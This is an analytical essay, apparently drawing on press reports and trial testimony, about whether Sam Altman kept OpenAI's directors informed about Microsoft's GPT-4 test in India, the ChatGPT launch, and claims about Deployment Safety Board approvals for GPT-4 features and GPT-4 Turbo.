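Hagey's account appeared in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 as an excerpt from a forthcoming book about OpenAI. The education company DeepLearning.AI summarized the excerpt in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. According to the summary, Altman failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety committee (the DSB).

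The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test without the DSB's approval, which would mean that Altman knew beforehand and could have objected. DeepLearning.AI says only that he did not pass the information on, which would also be true if he had learned about the test afterwards. Both were summarising Hagey, so they count as one source, and the stronger wording may be thezvi's own interpretation. In 2023, thezvi had already concluded that Altman deserved to be dismissed.

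The difference affects how much blame Altman bears. If he agreed to the test in advance, he helped bypass a review his own company had set up, and then kept quiet about it. If he found out when Bing's behaviour became news, his only failure was not telling the directors. The available evidence that he didn't tell them is much stronger than the evidence that he approved the test.

Altman could have raised the matter that same winter, when he discussed the DSB's approval of several new GPT-4 features with the directors. Hearing about those approvals, a director would naturally assume that Microsoft was also bringing its GPT-4 deployments to the DSB. If Altman already knew about the India deployment, leaving it out gave the directors a misleading impression of how well the process was working.

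TechCrunch lists the deployment among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal, so at least some directors must have known about it by November 2023. They evidently did not learn of it from Altman, and the DSB had no known duty to tell them. Their source was most likely an employee or another executive. Brockman and Sutskever, as executives, may have known earlier than the independent directors.

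Tasha McCauley's deposition evidence at the trial fits this pattern, though her reported remarks are general. According to Piedmont Exedra, she listed lies and resistance to oversight among the directors' "buckets of concerns" about Altman, and said his behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events". She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's directors actually oversaw the for-profit business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Her remarks do not confirm who knew what about India, but they explain why an unreported test would have worried the directors even if it had done little damage.

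### How much an unapproved test mattered

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the India test in May 2026, when Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. She had worked in 2024 on a team that studied the risks of AGI, and she left after OpenAI told her it was dissolving the team. According to TechCrunch, she testified that the model did not pose a huge risk but that the precedent mattered.

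The known harm supports the first half of her assessment. Users received insults and wild claims, which are unpleasant and could be worse for someone in distress, but nobody has linked the India test to a serious injury or a security breach. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public only a few months later. If the test differed from an approved launch only in its timing, the missing approval can look like a paperwork problem.

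But OpenAI did much of its safety work on GPT-4 during those months, so Microsoft's users in India were probably talking to a version on which that work was incomplete. Microsoft may have added its own safeguards, but the complaints suggest that any it added were inadequate. A review before deployment is supposed to establish whether a model is harmless, and nobody could have known in 2022 that this one would turn out to be fairly harmless.

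Thezvi argues that releasing Sydney did more lasting harm, because its conversations ended up in the data used to train later AI systems and so plausibly affected every model that followed. This is speculative, and it fits the February launch better than the India test, because Sydney's outbursts after the launch were front-page news, while hardly anyone noticed the forum posts from India until Schmidt drew attention to them that same month.

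Campbell's point about precedent does not depend on any of this. If Microsoft tested GPT-4, the first model eligible for DSB review, on the public without approval and faced no consequences, the companies showed their staff that a product team could skip the review. The next team to do so might have had a more dangerous model. Such a precedent does harm mainly by changing what people expect, so the harm is hard to measure, and there is no direct evidence that a later team cited the India test as an excuse.

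David Schizer, the nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's lawyers, similarly testified that it would be unacceptable for Altman not to give the directors complete and reliable information. Asked about another release, he added that directors could not accept false statements about a safety review even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that the facts Musk's lawyers gave him were true, so his testimony does not help establish what happened in India. It still counters the defence that no harm was done, because directors cannot oversee safety reviews if they hear about a skipped one only when something goes wrong.

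### Microsoft, the DSB's rules and OpenAI's management

Microsoft probably broke the DSB's rules, but this is not proven without the rules themselves or the DSB's minutes. Microsoft ran Bing, chose to offer GPT-4 to its users in India and was one of the two companies that had agreed to the review. The published triggers for review appear to cover the test, and Shaw did not claim in the denial that the DSB had approved it. The main doubt is whether someone at OpenAI with the authority to do so had agreed to the test or waived the review.

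A second possibility is that the rules had a gap. Without a published definition of deployment, a Microsoft manager could have believed that a small trial did not need approval. But this does not explain why people at OpenAI regarded the lack of approval as a failure. Kokotajlo's informant evidently thought that the requirement applied, and so did Toner.

There is better evidence of a gap in how the companies enforced the rules. In Kokotajlo's account, some OpenAI employees only "believed" that the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, so they apparently weren't sure where Microsoft was using OpenAI's model. If Kokotajlo was told correctly, the DSB learned of the test from reports about the chatbot's behaviour, not from a notice by Microsoft. The DSB needed Microsoft to notify it of every use of the model, or some way for OpenAI to check. A clearer definition of deployment would not have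 fixed this.

The DSB also seems to have had no agreed response to a deployment it discovered late. It could have made the February launch conditional on an explanation, but by Kokotajlo's account it did nothing to stop the rollout, and no penalty is publicly known. Microsoft may therefore have faced no consequences for breaking the rule, which would have made the rule easy to ignore however well the companies had drafted it.

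The case against OpenAI's management concerns what it did after someone at OpenAI learned of the test. Employees knew about it, and by Kokotajlo's account so did the DSB, on which OpenAI presumably had representatives. Hagey reported that Altman did not tell the directors. OpenAI's partner had apparently bypassed a joint safety review of OpenAI's most powerful model, and it is hard to think of a good reason for not telling them.

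This did not necessarily break a written rule, because no published provision required Altman or the DSB to report unapproved deployments to the directors. Altman could also say that the test was Microsoft's responsibility and too small to bring to them. That would be more persuasive if he had learned of the test late and believed that the GPT-4 review had since dealt with the problem, and much less so if he had known in 2022, when the directors could still have asked for answers before Bing's launch in February.

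Newspapers covered Sydney's behaviour widely in February, but the directors could not have learned from them that Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, so they needed someone at OpenAI to tell them.

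## The launch of ChatGPT without notice to the directors

Unlike Microsoft's India test, ChatGPT was OpenAI's own product, and Altman had pressed for its early release. OpenAI put it online on 30 November 2022 with a blog post and a single tweet from him. Helen Toner says nobody told the directors beforehand. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in an episode of the podcast The TED AI Show released on 28 May 2024. Bloomberg covered the episode in *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*.

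She gave the launch as one example of Altman withholding information from the directors over several years. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she also said he could always find an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for any single incident. There is a fairly good explanation of this kind for the ChatGPT launch.

### What the directors of the time have said

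Toner repeated her account in a video deposition that the jury in Musk v. Altman watched on 6 May 2026. Robertson, Lopatto and Field report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that she found out about the launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* quotes the same sentence with an ellipsis in place of "very", so she seems to say that the directors heard nothing, when she was saying that they heard too little. She took the episode as a sign that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

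A Business Insider report, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, says Toner first learned of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the directors knew about it. This differs from the Twitter story, but the two are consistent if the employee asked around the time of the launch and Toner saw the screenshots soon afterwards. If the employee asked before 30 November, at least one other director had a hint in advance. Either way, Toner did not hear about the release from Altman, and the employee evidently suspected that the directors might not know.

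Tasha McCauley's evidence supports Toner's. TechCrunch's account of her testimony includes Altman's failure to tell the directors about the decision to launch ChatGPT. McCauley told the court that the directors' "primary way" of overseeing the company "was being called into question".

Shivon Zilis testified in person on the day the jury watched Toner's deposition. She said the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first concern about Altman she raised internally. The directors must have objected after the launch, since they could hardly have complained about it before they had heard of it, but Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* presents their concern as turmoil during preparations for the release.

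Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink, and Musk's lawyers represented her at the trial. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy mocked her for recalling messages that she had not remembered in her deposition. But Zilis left the board in March 2023 and had no part in dismissing Altman, so she did not need the ChatGPT episode to justify that decision. According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), she considered him a friend when she was a director and sent him a sympathetic text after his dismissal. Hindsight probably influenced her description of ChatGPT as a "massive thing".

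She presumably used "entire board" to mean the six directors outside management. Adam D'Angelo has apparently not commented publicly on the launch. The evidence for Reid Hoffman and Will Hurd is again what Toner, McCauley and Zilis have said about the directors as a group.

Of the three executives on the board, Altman certainly knew about the launch, and Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever almost certainly did. But they may have had few casual opportunities to tell the other directors. In the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he dealt with Toner and McCauley infrequently in 2023 and saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the directors met. If contact was similar in 2022, someone would have had to make a point of telling the outside directors.

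### Two weeks in November

OpenAI had time to notify its directors before the launch. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the team debated whether to wait for GPT-4, or at least for a more polished product. Altman and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was not a director, argued for an early release. Both thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Schulman made the final decision about two weeks before the end of November, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to meet the date.

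Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the OpenAI Podcast that there was still "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch. An email to the directors in mid-November would therefore have described a plan that might still change, but so does most advance notice.

### The case that no notice was due

OpenAI's staff called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview" and had reasons to expect little from it. The company had shown a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference earlier that year, and it attracted almost no interest. About 50 friends and relatives of the team tried the prototype, and only about 10 percent used it every day. Facebook had just withdrawn its own bot, Galactica, after it generated false research.

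In a company Slack poll, most employees predicted between 10,000 and 50,000 users. The Verge says one person suggested a million and colleagues called this wildly optimistic. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes a slightly different account from The Atlantic, in which employees ran a betting pool on the number of users in the first week and the highest guess was 100,000. These may be separate contests or different memories of the same one.

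The underlying technology was not new either. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) draws on interviews with four people who had worked on ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors and developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. Schulman said standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability. OpenAI had added conversational training data and made the model easier to use.

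Altman announced the launch publicly, so all this is a strong defence against the charge that he hid it, but a weaker one against the charge that he kept the directors poorly informed. Even a product too small to need the directors' approval can be worth telling them about, and he could have done so by email, without a vote or a meeting.

Some people at OpenAI also appear to have thought the timing mattered. The Verge cites a New York Times report that team members feared competitors would release chatbots first. Willison, in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, concludes that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged. Rushing out a product ahead of rivals is a strategic decision even if the company expects few users, and directors with a duty to put the mission before profit would want to know about it.

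In *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, Thezvi, usually a harsh critic of Altman, says a company should tell its directors even about research previews. As an isolated incident, though, he would call the silence about ChatGPT "a serious process failure but ultimately not that big a deal", and he gives it weight only as part of a longer pattern. That seems about right for the period before the launch. But Liam Fedus, an OpenAI researcher, recalls that the team realised the next day that the release was big. From then on Altman had every reason to brief the directors, and it is not clear how soon he did.

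### Replies from OpenAI and Altman

Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board by May 2024, told the podcast in a statement that the directors were "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He and another new director, Larry Summers, also replied in The Economist to an article by Toner and McCauley. Most of their reply relied on a law firm's review of Altman's dismissal. They also wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "as a research project" and that its model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. Business Insider presented this passage as their response to Toner's remark about Twitter.

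Taylor and Summers did not write that anyone had told the directors in advance, and their passage reads more like an explanation of why nobody did. Neither was a director in 2022, so they had no first-hand knowledge of what Altman had told the directors at the time.

Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI’s future on the line* (2026). He was answering a general accusation of dishonesty. His denial is compatible with Toner's account, because he could have failed to mention ChatGPT without meaning to deceive anyone. The outside directors may have known in general terms that OpenAI was working on chatbots, but Toner's complaint is that they did not know this one was about to be released to the public.

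OpenAI has since described ChatGPT in much grander terms when that helped its case, writing in its counterclaims against Musk that ChatGPT attracted users "on an unprecedented scale" (OpenAI, 2025). That does not contradict Taylor and Summers, who were describing what OpenAI intended in November 2022.

### Safety checks before the launch

There is no public record of the DSB reviewing ChatGPT. OpenAI later said that GPT-4 was the first deployment eligible for DSB review, which suggests that the DSB did not review ChatGPT. Heaven's interviewees, who gave the fullest account of the safety checks, did not mention the DSB.

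Team members described comparing ChatGPT informally with earlier models. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the team had not considered it "a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 was already in use and seemed safe enough. Testers found unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5 produced the same kinds. Schulman worried most that the model made things up. The team decided to go ahead after what he called "limited evaluations" suggested that it was somewhat more factual and safer than other models.

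OpenAI also did some extra red-teaming. Leike said that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model" and that outside groups did the same. The Verge reports that the team spent much of its final two weeks on red-teaming because it had not yet tested the system's security vulnerabilities. Leike's account is hard to reconcile with The Atlantic's report that many employees, including some in safety functions, did not realise the launch had happened. Leike may have been exaggerating, or people may have tested the model without knowing when it would come out.

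The Atlantic's detail also means that a director who called a contact on the safety staff in the last week of November, looking for a second source, might have learned nothing about the launch.

A DSB review might not have added much at that date, since Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Comparing ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 was a reasonable way to check whether the model itself had become more dangerous, but a poor way to anticipate problems that depended on how many people used it. Many schools soon banned ChatGPT because of cheating, and Agarwal said its popularity had made known issues "bubble up and become critical".

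### Three possible triggers for notice

If management has to tell the directors only about important launches, someone has to predict which launches will be important. OpenAI's staff greatly underestimated ChatGPT. It passed a million users within five days, at least 20 times what most of them had predicted and ten times the highest guess in their betting pool. Two months after launch, it had more than 30 million. The people making the predictions had built the product and tested it on their friends, so Altman would probably have done no better.

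A notice rule could instead depend on the model's capability, the number of users, or whether the release gives people a new kind of access. The table applies each criterion to ChatGPT and to Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, assuming for the comparison that OpenAI's management knew about both beforehand.

| Trigger for notice | ChatGPT | GPT-4 in Bing in India |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | Missed: similar to models already in use | Caught: a new and stronger model |
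| Predicted number of users | Missed, unless the threshold was very low | Probably missed: a limited test |
| Actual number of users | Caught within days, but after the launch | Probably missed: a limited test |
| A new kind of access | Caught: the first of these models offered directly to the public | Uncertain: Bing users in India already had a chatbot |

A capability trigger makes sense for dangers that come from what a model can do, such as helping someone build a weapon. OpenAI later adopted a version of this trigger in its Preparedness Framework. According to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023), safety reports were to go to both executives and directors. Even with a capability trigger, ChatGPT would probably have looked like a modest update to GPT-3.5.

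A rule requiring OpenAI to notify the directors based on predicted users would have relied on the same mistaken forecast. With a threshold of 100,000, OpenAI would have had no reason to notify anyone. A threshold of 10,000 would have covered ChatGPT, but probably also many minor releases. A rule based on actual users wouldn't need a forecast, but the directors would still have learned of the launch from Twitter first. Such a rule would be more useful with a cap. OpenAI could have opened ChatGPT to 100,000 people without telling the directors, and then had to notify them before admitting more. The wrong forecast would have done less damage, because the launch would have paused at the cap. But OpenAI would have had to turn away users during a successful launch, and Altman might well have resisted that.

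Only the access trigger would clearly have applied to ChatGPT before its launch. OpenAI had offered its earlier models to software developers, and Heaven notes that it had not pitched any of them to the public. According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of an interview with the product's head, OpenAI wanted feedback directly from consumers because feedback through developers reached it second-hand. It had also tried narrower tools, such as meeting bots and coding assistants, but people used them for everything else the model could do. So OpenAI knew before the launch that it was giving the public an open-ended chat service, and it could have applied the access trigger without predicting how popular the service would be.

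People would still argue over what counts as new access. A manager could have said that ChatGPT was only an easier way to use a model that outsiders already used. A phone app or a voice feature might also count, and directors may stop reading the notices if they receive one every week. A written list of examples would help, such as a first release to consumers, to children or in a new country. The rule would also need a separate capability trigger to be sure of catching cases like the India test.

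Telling the directors in advance probably would not have stopped the launch. Most of them would have had little reason to object to a small preview of a chatbot built on an existing model. But they could have asked what would happen if the preview grew larger than expected, and who would be available to deal with it. Turley has said that if he had known ChatGPT would be a big deal, he would not have wanted to ship it just before a holiday week.

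## Disputed statements about which reviews had been passed or were needed

The complaint about ChatGPT is that Altman told the directors nothing before the launch. Toner also said in the May 2024 podcast that Altman had given them "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes" on multiple occasions. As a result, she said, the directors could hardly know how well those processes were working or what needed to change. *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) quotes OpenAI's reply, which addressed the reasons for Altman's dismissal but not whether the information had been inaccurate.

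In the winter of 2022, according to Hagey, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three new GPT-4 features when it had approved only one. According to Mira Murati, he falsely told her in 2023 that OpenAI's legal department had excused a new model from DSB review.

### Three GPT-4 features

Hagey's reporting is the main source for the number of features. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises that reporting, describes the features as three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. According to Hagey, Toner asked for proof of the approvals and found only one approval.

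McCauley confirmed part of this under oath. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) prints an extract from her 2025 deposition in which a lawyer lists incidents that led the directors to dismiss Altman, including his statement that the DSB had approved all three enhancements. McCauley answered, "Yes, that was a factor." Her answer supports the claim that Altman made the statement and that it covered three enhancements. She did not say in that answer how many the DSB had actually approved, so the figure of one still depends on Hagey's sources, who may well have included Toner.

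"Winter 2022" almost certainly means the end of the year, around or soon after ChatGPT's launch. Toner testified that OpenAI first demonstrated GPT-4 to the directors in the summer of 2022, so they knew about the model months before the public did and could ask about it, which they could not do with ChatGPT. If the conversation took place in December, the directors had also just learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, which gave them a new reason to check what Altman told them.

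Neither McCauley's answer nor the summaries of Hagey's reporting identify the three features. The word "controversial" suggests that people at OpenAI disagreed about releasing them. If so, the directors would have given the DSB's approval a good deal of weight, because it would have meant somebody had examined the objections and decided the features were safe enough.

### Why a new feature can need its own review

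Reviewers test a model with particular kinds of input, safeguards and capabilities. A new feature can change any of these, so the earlier results may no longer apply.

Suppose the DSB has approved a model that reads and writes only text, and OpenAI wants to let it read images as well. A user could then upload a photograph of a stranger and ask who it is. The original testers could not have tried this, so their results don't show whether the model would refuse. Or suppose OpenAI connects the model to an email account. Without that connection, a person has to send any convincing fraudulent message the model writes. With it, the model could send thousands by itself, so the risk would be very different even if the text were identical.

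Fine-tuning, which means letting customers train a model further on their own examples, raises another problem. It changes the model's weights, and with them possibly its habit of refusing dangerous requests. The DSB would have approved one model, and each customer would be using a slightly different one. (These are illustrations, and the three features of 2022 may have been nothing like them.)

According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. If she is right, reviewers cannot predict how a feature will behave from the basic model's test results, so they have to test the feature itself.

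Many changes, such as a new price or a redesigned menu, don't need DSB approval, and staff would soon stop consulting the DSB if it insisted on reviewing them. But the three GPT-4 features seem to have needed approval. The DSB considered at least one of them, and Altman reportedly claimed that all three had been approved. If he had thought that two of them didn't need approval, he could have told the directors so.

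### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

The jury in Musk v. Altman watched Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel and later became chief strategy officer. According to Peters, she confirmed that what Altman and Kwon were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the DSB reviewed the model.

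A lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had told the truth in the statement. She said no. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports the same answer. It also reports that when counsel asked whether Altman had been candid and honest with her by the autumn of 2023, Murati paused for a long time and said "not always".

She was asked only whether, as she understood it, the statement was true, and she answered "no." Several news reports say she testified that Altman lied, which goes further than her answer. Her testimony is good evidence that the statement was false, but weaker evidence that Altman knew it was false when he made it.

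Peters does not name the model, but other evidence shows it was GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley agreed in her deposition that another incident behind the dismissal was Altman's misrepresentation that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need review. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, called the episode "the Turbo matter" when questioning Sutskever about it. The claim and the lawyer it involved are the same in each account.

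The accounts differ on how firmly Kwon contradicted Altman. In Hagey's version, as summarised in Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Altman made the claim in a Slack message and the lawyer flatly denied ever telling him that. Murati reportedly testified only that the two men's accounts did not match, which could also be true if Kwon gave a more qualified answer. He might have told her, for example, that the rules did not clearly require a review but that OpenAI should have one anyway.

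It is also unclear whom Altman told. According to one report of Toner's testimony, he told the directors that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review. But when McCauley confirmed the incident, she added that "we saw screenshots to that effect", which suggests that the directors read his claim in messages to Murati. If so, he misinformed an executive, and the directors found out from evidence she had kept. The claim about the three GPT-4 features would then be the only well-documented false statement about the DSB made directly to the directors. Toner's "multiple occasions" may include others, but she has not publicly described them in similar detail.

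### Sutskever's memo and what he knew

Ilya Sutskever included the GPT-4 Turbo episode in a 52-page memo he sent to the three independent directors before they voted to dismiss Altman. On the opening page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and he headed one section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Sutskever said he wrote the memo because the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots.

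Eddy questioned him about that section on 1 October 2025, near the end of a long deposition. He agreed that all its screenshots had come from Murati. He said he had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo and did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. When she asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he said he had once thought he knew, "through secondhand knowledge", but now realised that he hadn't known.

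These answers weaken the memo a good deal. A reader in 2023 could easily have thought that Sutskever, the chief scientist, was confirming what Murati, the chief technology officer, was saying, when he was only passing on her account. Elsewhere in the memo, he also repeated an allegation about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, which Murati had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever testified, "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," and he did not check the allegation with Lightcap.

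He did not withdraw the accusation, though. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge in such matters, and now regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

The directors could have investigated further themselves. Sutskever's memo suggested several employees they might talk to, but he did not know whether they had done so and could not recall discussing it with them. Calling Kwon would have taken a few minutes, but it would have been risky because Kwon worked for Altman, and Sutskever feared that Altman would "find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of the discussions. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, Sutskever said that it hadn't occurred to him, though secrecy would have been a good reason for not doing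 so.

He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the memo, which may have made him too ready to believe Murati. By the time of the deposition, his financial interest in OpenAI had grown since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. That may have made him more willing to concede points to its counsel.

The table sets out how each person knew about the exchange.

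| Person | Account of the GPT-4 Turbo exchange | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Murati | Altman's claim about the legal department was untrue | Dealt with both Altman and Kwon |
| Sutskever | Altman lied to Murati | Murati's word and her screenshots |
| McCauley | Altman misrepresented the legal department's view | Screenshots |
| Kwon | Denied having said it, according to Hagey | Would know what he had told Altman |
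| Altman | No detailed public answer | Would know what Kwon had told him |

Only Murati has given first-hand evidence, so her reliability matters more than how many people repeat the story. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, finds that her documents "mostly confuse her own story". Murati supplied much of the material against Altman, then put her name first on the staff letter seeking his return. She now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

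None of this gives much reason to think she invented the conversation with Kwon. In November 2023 she wanted Altman to return, so she was hardly a determined enemy, and his message to her was in writing. She also played down her complaint, testifying that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her. She gave GPT-4 Turbo as an example of how he made her job harder, not as a safety emergency.

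### Whether the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave the jury a different version, in which Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. According to Piedmont Exedra, he asked the nonprofit expert David Schizer to assume this, rather than presenting it as an established fact. Thezvi also writes as though OpenAI had decided not to take the model to the DSB.

Murati's account is the better evidence because she was describing something she had done herself. Her version is also less damaging to OpenAI, though she was giving evidence critical of Altman. Both accounts could be partly right if she sent the model to the DSB but the review finished only after the November 2023 launch. That seems unlikely, since a precautionary review is not much use after a launch, but neither company has published a DSB decision that would settle the question.

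If the DSB did review the model before release, Altman's statement did not lead to the release of an unreviewed model, though it could have if Murati had accepted it.

### Altman's and Kwon's side

Neither man appears to have given a detailed public account of the exchange. At the trial, Molo mostly asked Altman about his honesty in general. Daily Journal reports that Altman said that he believed he was trustworthy and that he typically told the truth, though he had told the occasional lie. On being called deceptive and a liar, he said, "I have heard people say that." His lawyers later filed a brief objecting to Molo's tactics, according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. Altman's answers do little to establish what he told the directors about three features or what he told Murati about Kwon.

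Eddy's questions to Sutskever give a better idea of how OpenAI might defend Altman. She asked whether the DSB had in fact reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, whether Altman had opposed this, and whether Kwon had really been disturbed by his discussions with Altman. Together, the questions suggest an innocent version of events, in which Altman did not resist a review, the model got one and Kwon was not especially troubled, though a lawyer's questions are not evidence.

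She also asked whether Sutskever was sure that Kwon had been general counsel at the time, and he could not remember Kwon's title. The title matters because if somebody else was running the legal department by then, Altman might have been relying on that person, and Murati might have checked with the wrong lawyer. However, Sutskever's heading refers to "Jason's Opinion", so either Altman had named Kwon, or Sutskever and Murati had assumed that he meant Kwon.

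### Deliberate misstatement or honest confusion

Altman could have made an honest mistake about whether the DSB had approved the GPT-4 features in several ways. He might have known that the DSB was satisfied with GPT-4 in general and assumed this covered everything planned for it. The DSB might have cleared all three features for limited testing but only one for release. Or someone might have told him that the other two approvals were on the way.

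A document that Murati wrote in September 2022, a few months earlier, makes it easier to believe that Altman repeated a wrong count of approvals by mistake. She complained to him that he often told her a team was not moving fast enough while also saying that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. She asked him to come directly to her for information when he was unsure.

The directors were considering three features that were already controversial, and it was obviously important to be accurate about whether the DSB had approved them. If Altman was unsure, he could have said he would find out. Giving a definite answer without checking would have been careless at best.

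Altman could reasonably have thought that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review, because it could count as comparable to GPT-4 under the sorting rule he had described to senators. What he said about Kwon is a separate issue. Thezvi accepts that skipping the DSB would have been "not crazy" but considers it unacceptable to misreport the lawyer's opinion.

Confusion about the DSB's rules can explain why Altman thought the model was exempt, but it doesn't seem to explain why he attributed the decision to the legal department. If that was an honest mistake, he must have misunderstood something a lawyer told him, which is quite possible. A lawyer might cautiously say that an agreement "doesn't clearly require" a review, and a busy listener who wants to launch may remember that as permission.

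The claim was also easy to check, since Murati could ask Kwon. Someone planning a deception would do better to choose a claim that is harder to disprove, but people also tell careless lies, particularly if colleagues don't usually check.

Even a clear opinion from Kwon should not have settled whether GPT-4 Turbo needed DSB review. OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to the joint review, and it is hard to see why one company's lawyers could exempt a model on their own. Murati decided to send the model to the DSB, which let the joint body deal with the question regardless of what Kwon had said.

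Murati suggested another explanation when she said, of the problems that continued after Altman's return, that he told people what they wanted to hear. Directors worried about three contentious features would have liked to hear that the DSB had cleared them, and a technology chief preparing a launch might have been glad to have one review fewer. Someone with this habit gives reassuring answers without checking whether they are true. He need not believe them or plan to deceive anyone. On the available evidence, this explanation fits both episodes at least as well as a deliberate plan does, although it hardly excuses a chief executive talking about safety reviews.

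Both statements made a release look closer to ready than it was, and Altman had a commercial reason to want releases. Murati's 2022 document described $100 million in revenue as the company's most cited goal. Musk's lawyers wrote in a filing, quoted by Heath, that Microsoft had told Altman OpenAI needed to reach that figure to secure its next $10 billion. So OpenAI was under pressure to keep releasing products in the same winter that the directors were discussing the GPT-4 features.

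But the direction of the two errors is limited evidence of dishonesty, because people building a case against Altman collected the examples and would naturally have kept the ones that looked bad. If he had wrongly told someone that a feature still needed approval, the error would have led to an unnecessary review, and nobody would have included it in a memo about his dishonesty.

Altman's statement about GPT-4 Turbo was fairly clearly inaccurate, and his statement about the three features probably was too. It is much less certain whether he knew this. The complete Slack conversation and sworn evidence from Kwon would help a great deal with GPT-4 Turbo. For the features, the most useful documents would be the DSB's approvals and whatever Altman's staff sent him before he spoke to the directors.

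### A director who asked and an executive who checked

Toner could correct the statement about the features because she knew they existed, thought to ask for proof and could get it. If she had taken Altman's word, she and the other directors would presumably have kept believing that all three features had passed. It is unclear how long her check took or whether it delayed either of the unapproved features.

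Murati was in a stronger position than an independent director, who would have had to persuade Altman or the other directors to order a review. She could speak to Kwon as a colleague and had the authority to send the model to the DSB herself.

However, the directors did not automatically learn the result of Murati's check. They heard about GPT-4 Turbo because she and Sutskever chose to share the screenshots. According to Al-Sibai's summary of Hagey, Altman had brought a human resources representative to his one-to-one meetings with Murati for weeks, until she promised not to share certain information with the directors. This account probably also comes from Murati. If it is true, the executive best able to correct a false statement was under pressure to keep her complaints from the people who oversaw Altman.

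Directors who asked questions may have faced pressure too. Toner testified that D'Angelo became more engaged after seeing GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. She also testified that in April 2023 Altman emailed the directors to suggest D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large for him to stay. D'Angelo kept his seat, but Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to govern more actively. D'Angelo's company did, however, have a product that used models from OpenAI's competitors.

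OpenAI could have made both checks unnecessary with little effort. If the DSB had sent a list of its decisions straight to the directors, they would have seen that only one of the three features was on it. GPT-4 Turbo would have been harder to catch, because the DSB makes no decision on a model that nobody submits. The list would also have had to include releases exempted from review, along with who exempted them and why.

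## How the allegations were investigated and tried

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors, who had been deciding whether they could still trust Altman, dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He was chief executive again within days. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed for OpenAI why the directors had dismissed him and whether his conduct had required it. In 2026 a jury heard some of the same accusations in Musk v. Altman, but it decided only whether Musk had sued in time. Neither the directors, WilmerHale nor the jury publicly established which releases the DSB had approved.

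### The dismissal and the return

Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman: the independent directors D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, and Sutskever, whose vote gave them a majority. Their announcement gave no examples of what Altman had concealed or misstated, so outsiders could not tell whether the complaint concerned a launch, a contract or a personal quarrel.

The former directors later described launches and safety reviews mainly as examples of Altman's unreliability. In a podcast interview, Toner cited the ChatGPT launch and inaccurate information about safety processes. McCauley agreed under oath that the statement about three GPT-4 features was "a factor", which leaves open how large a factor it was.

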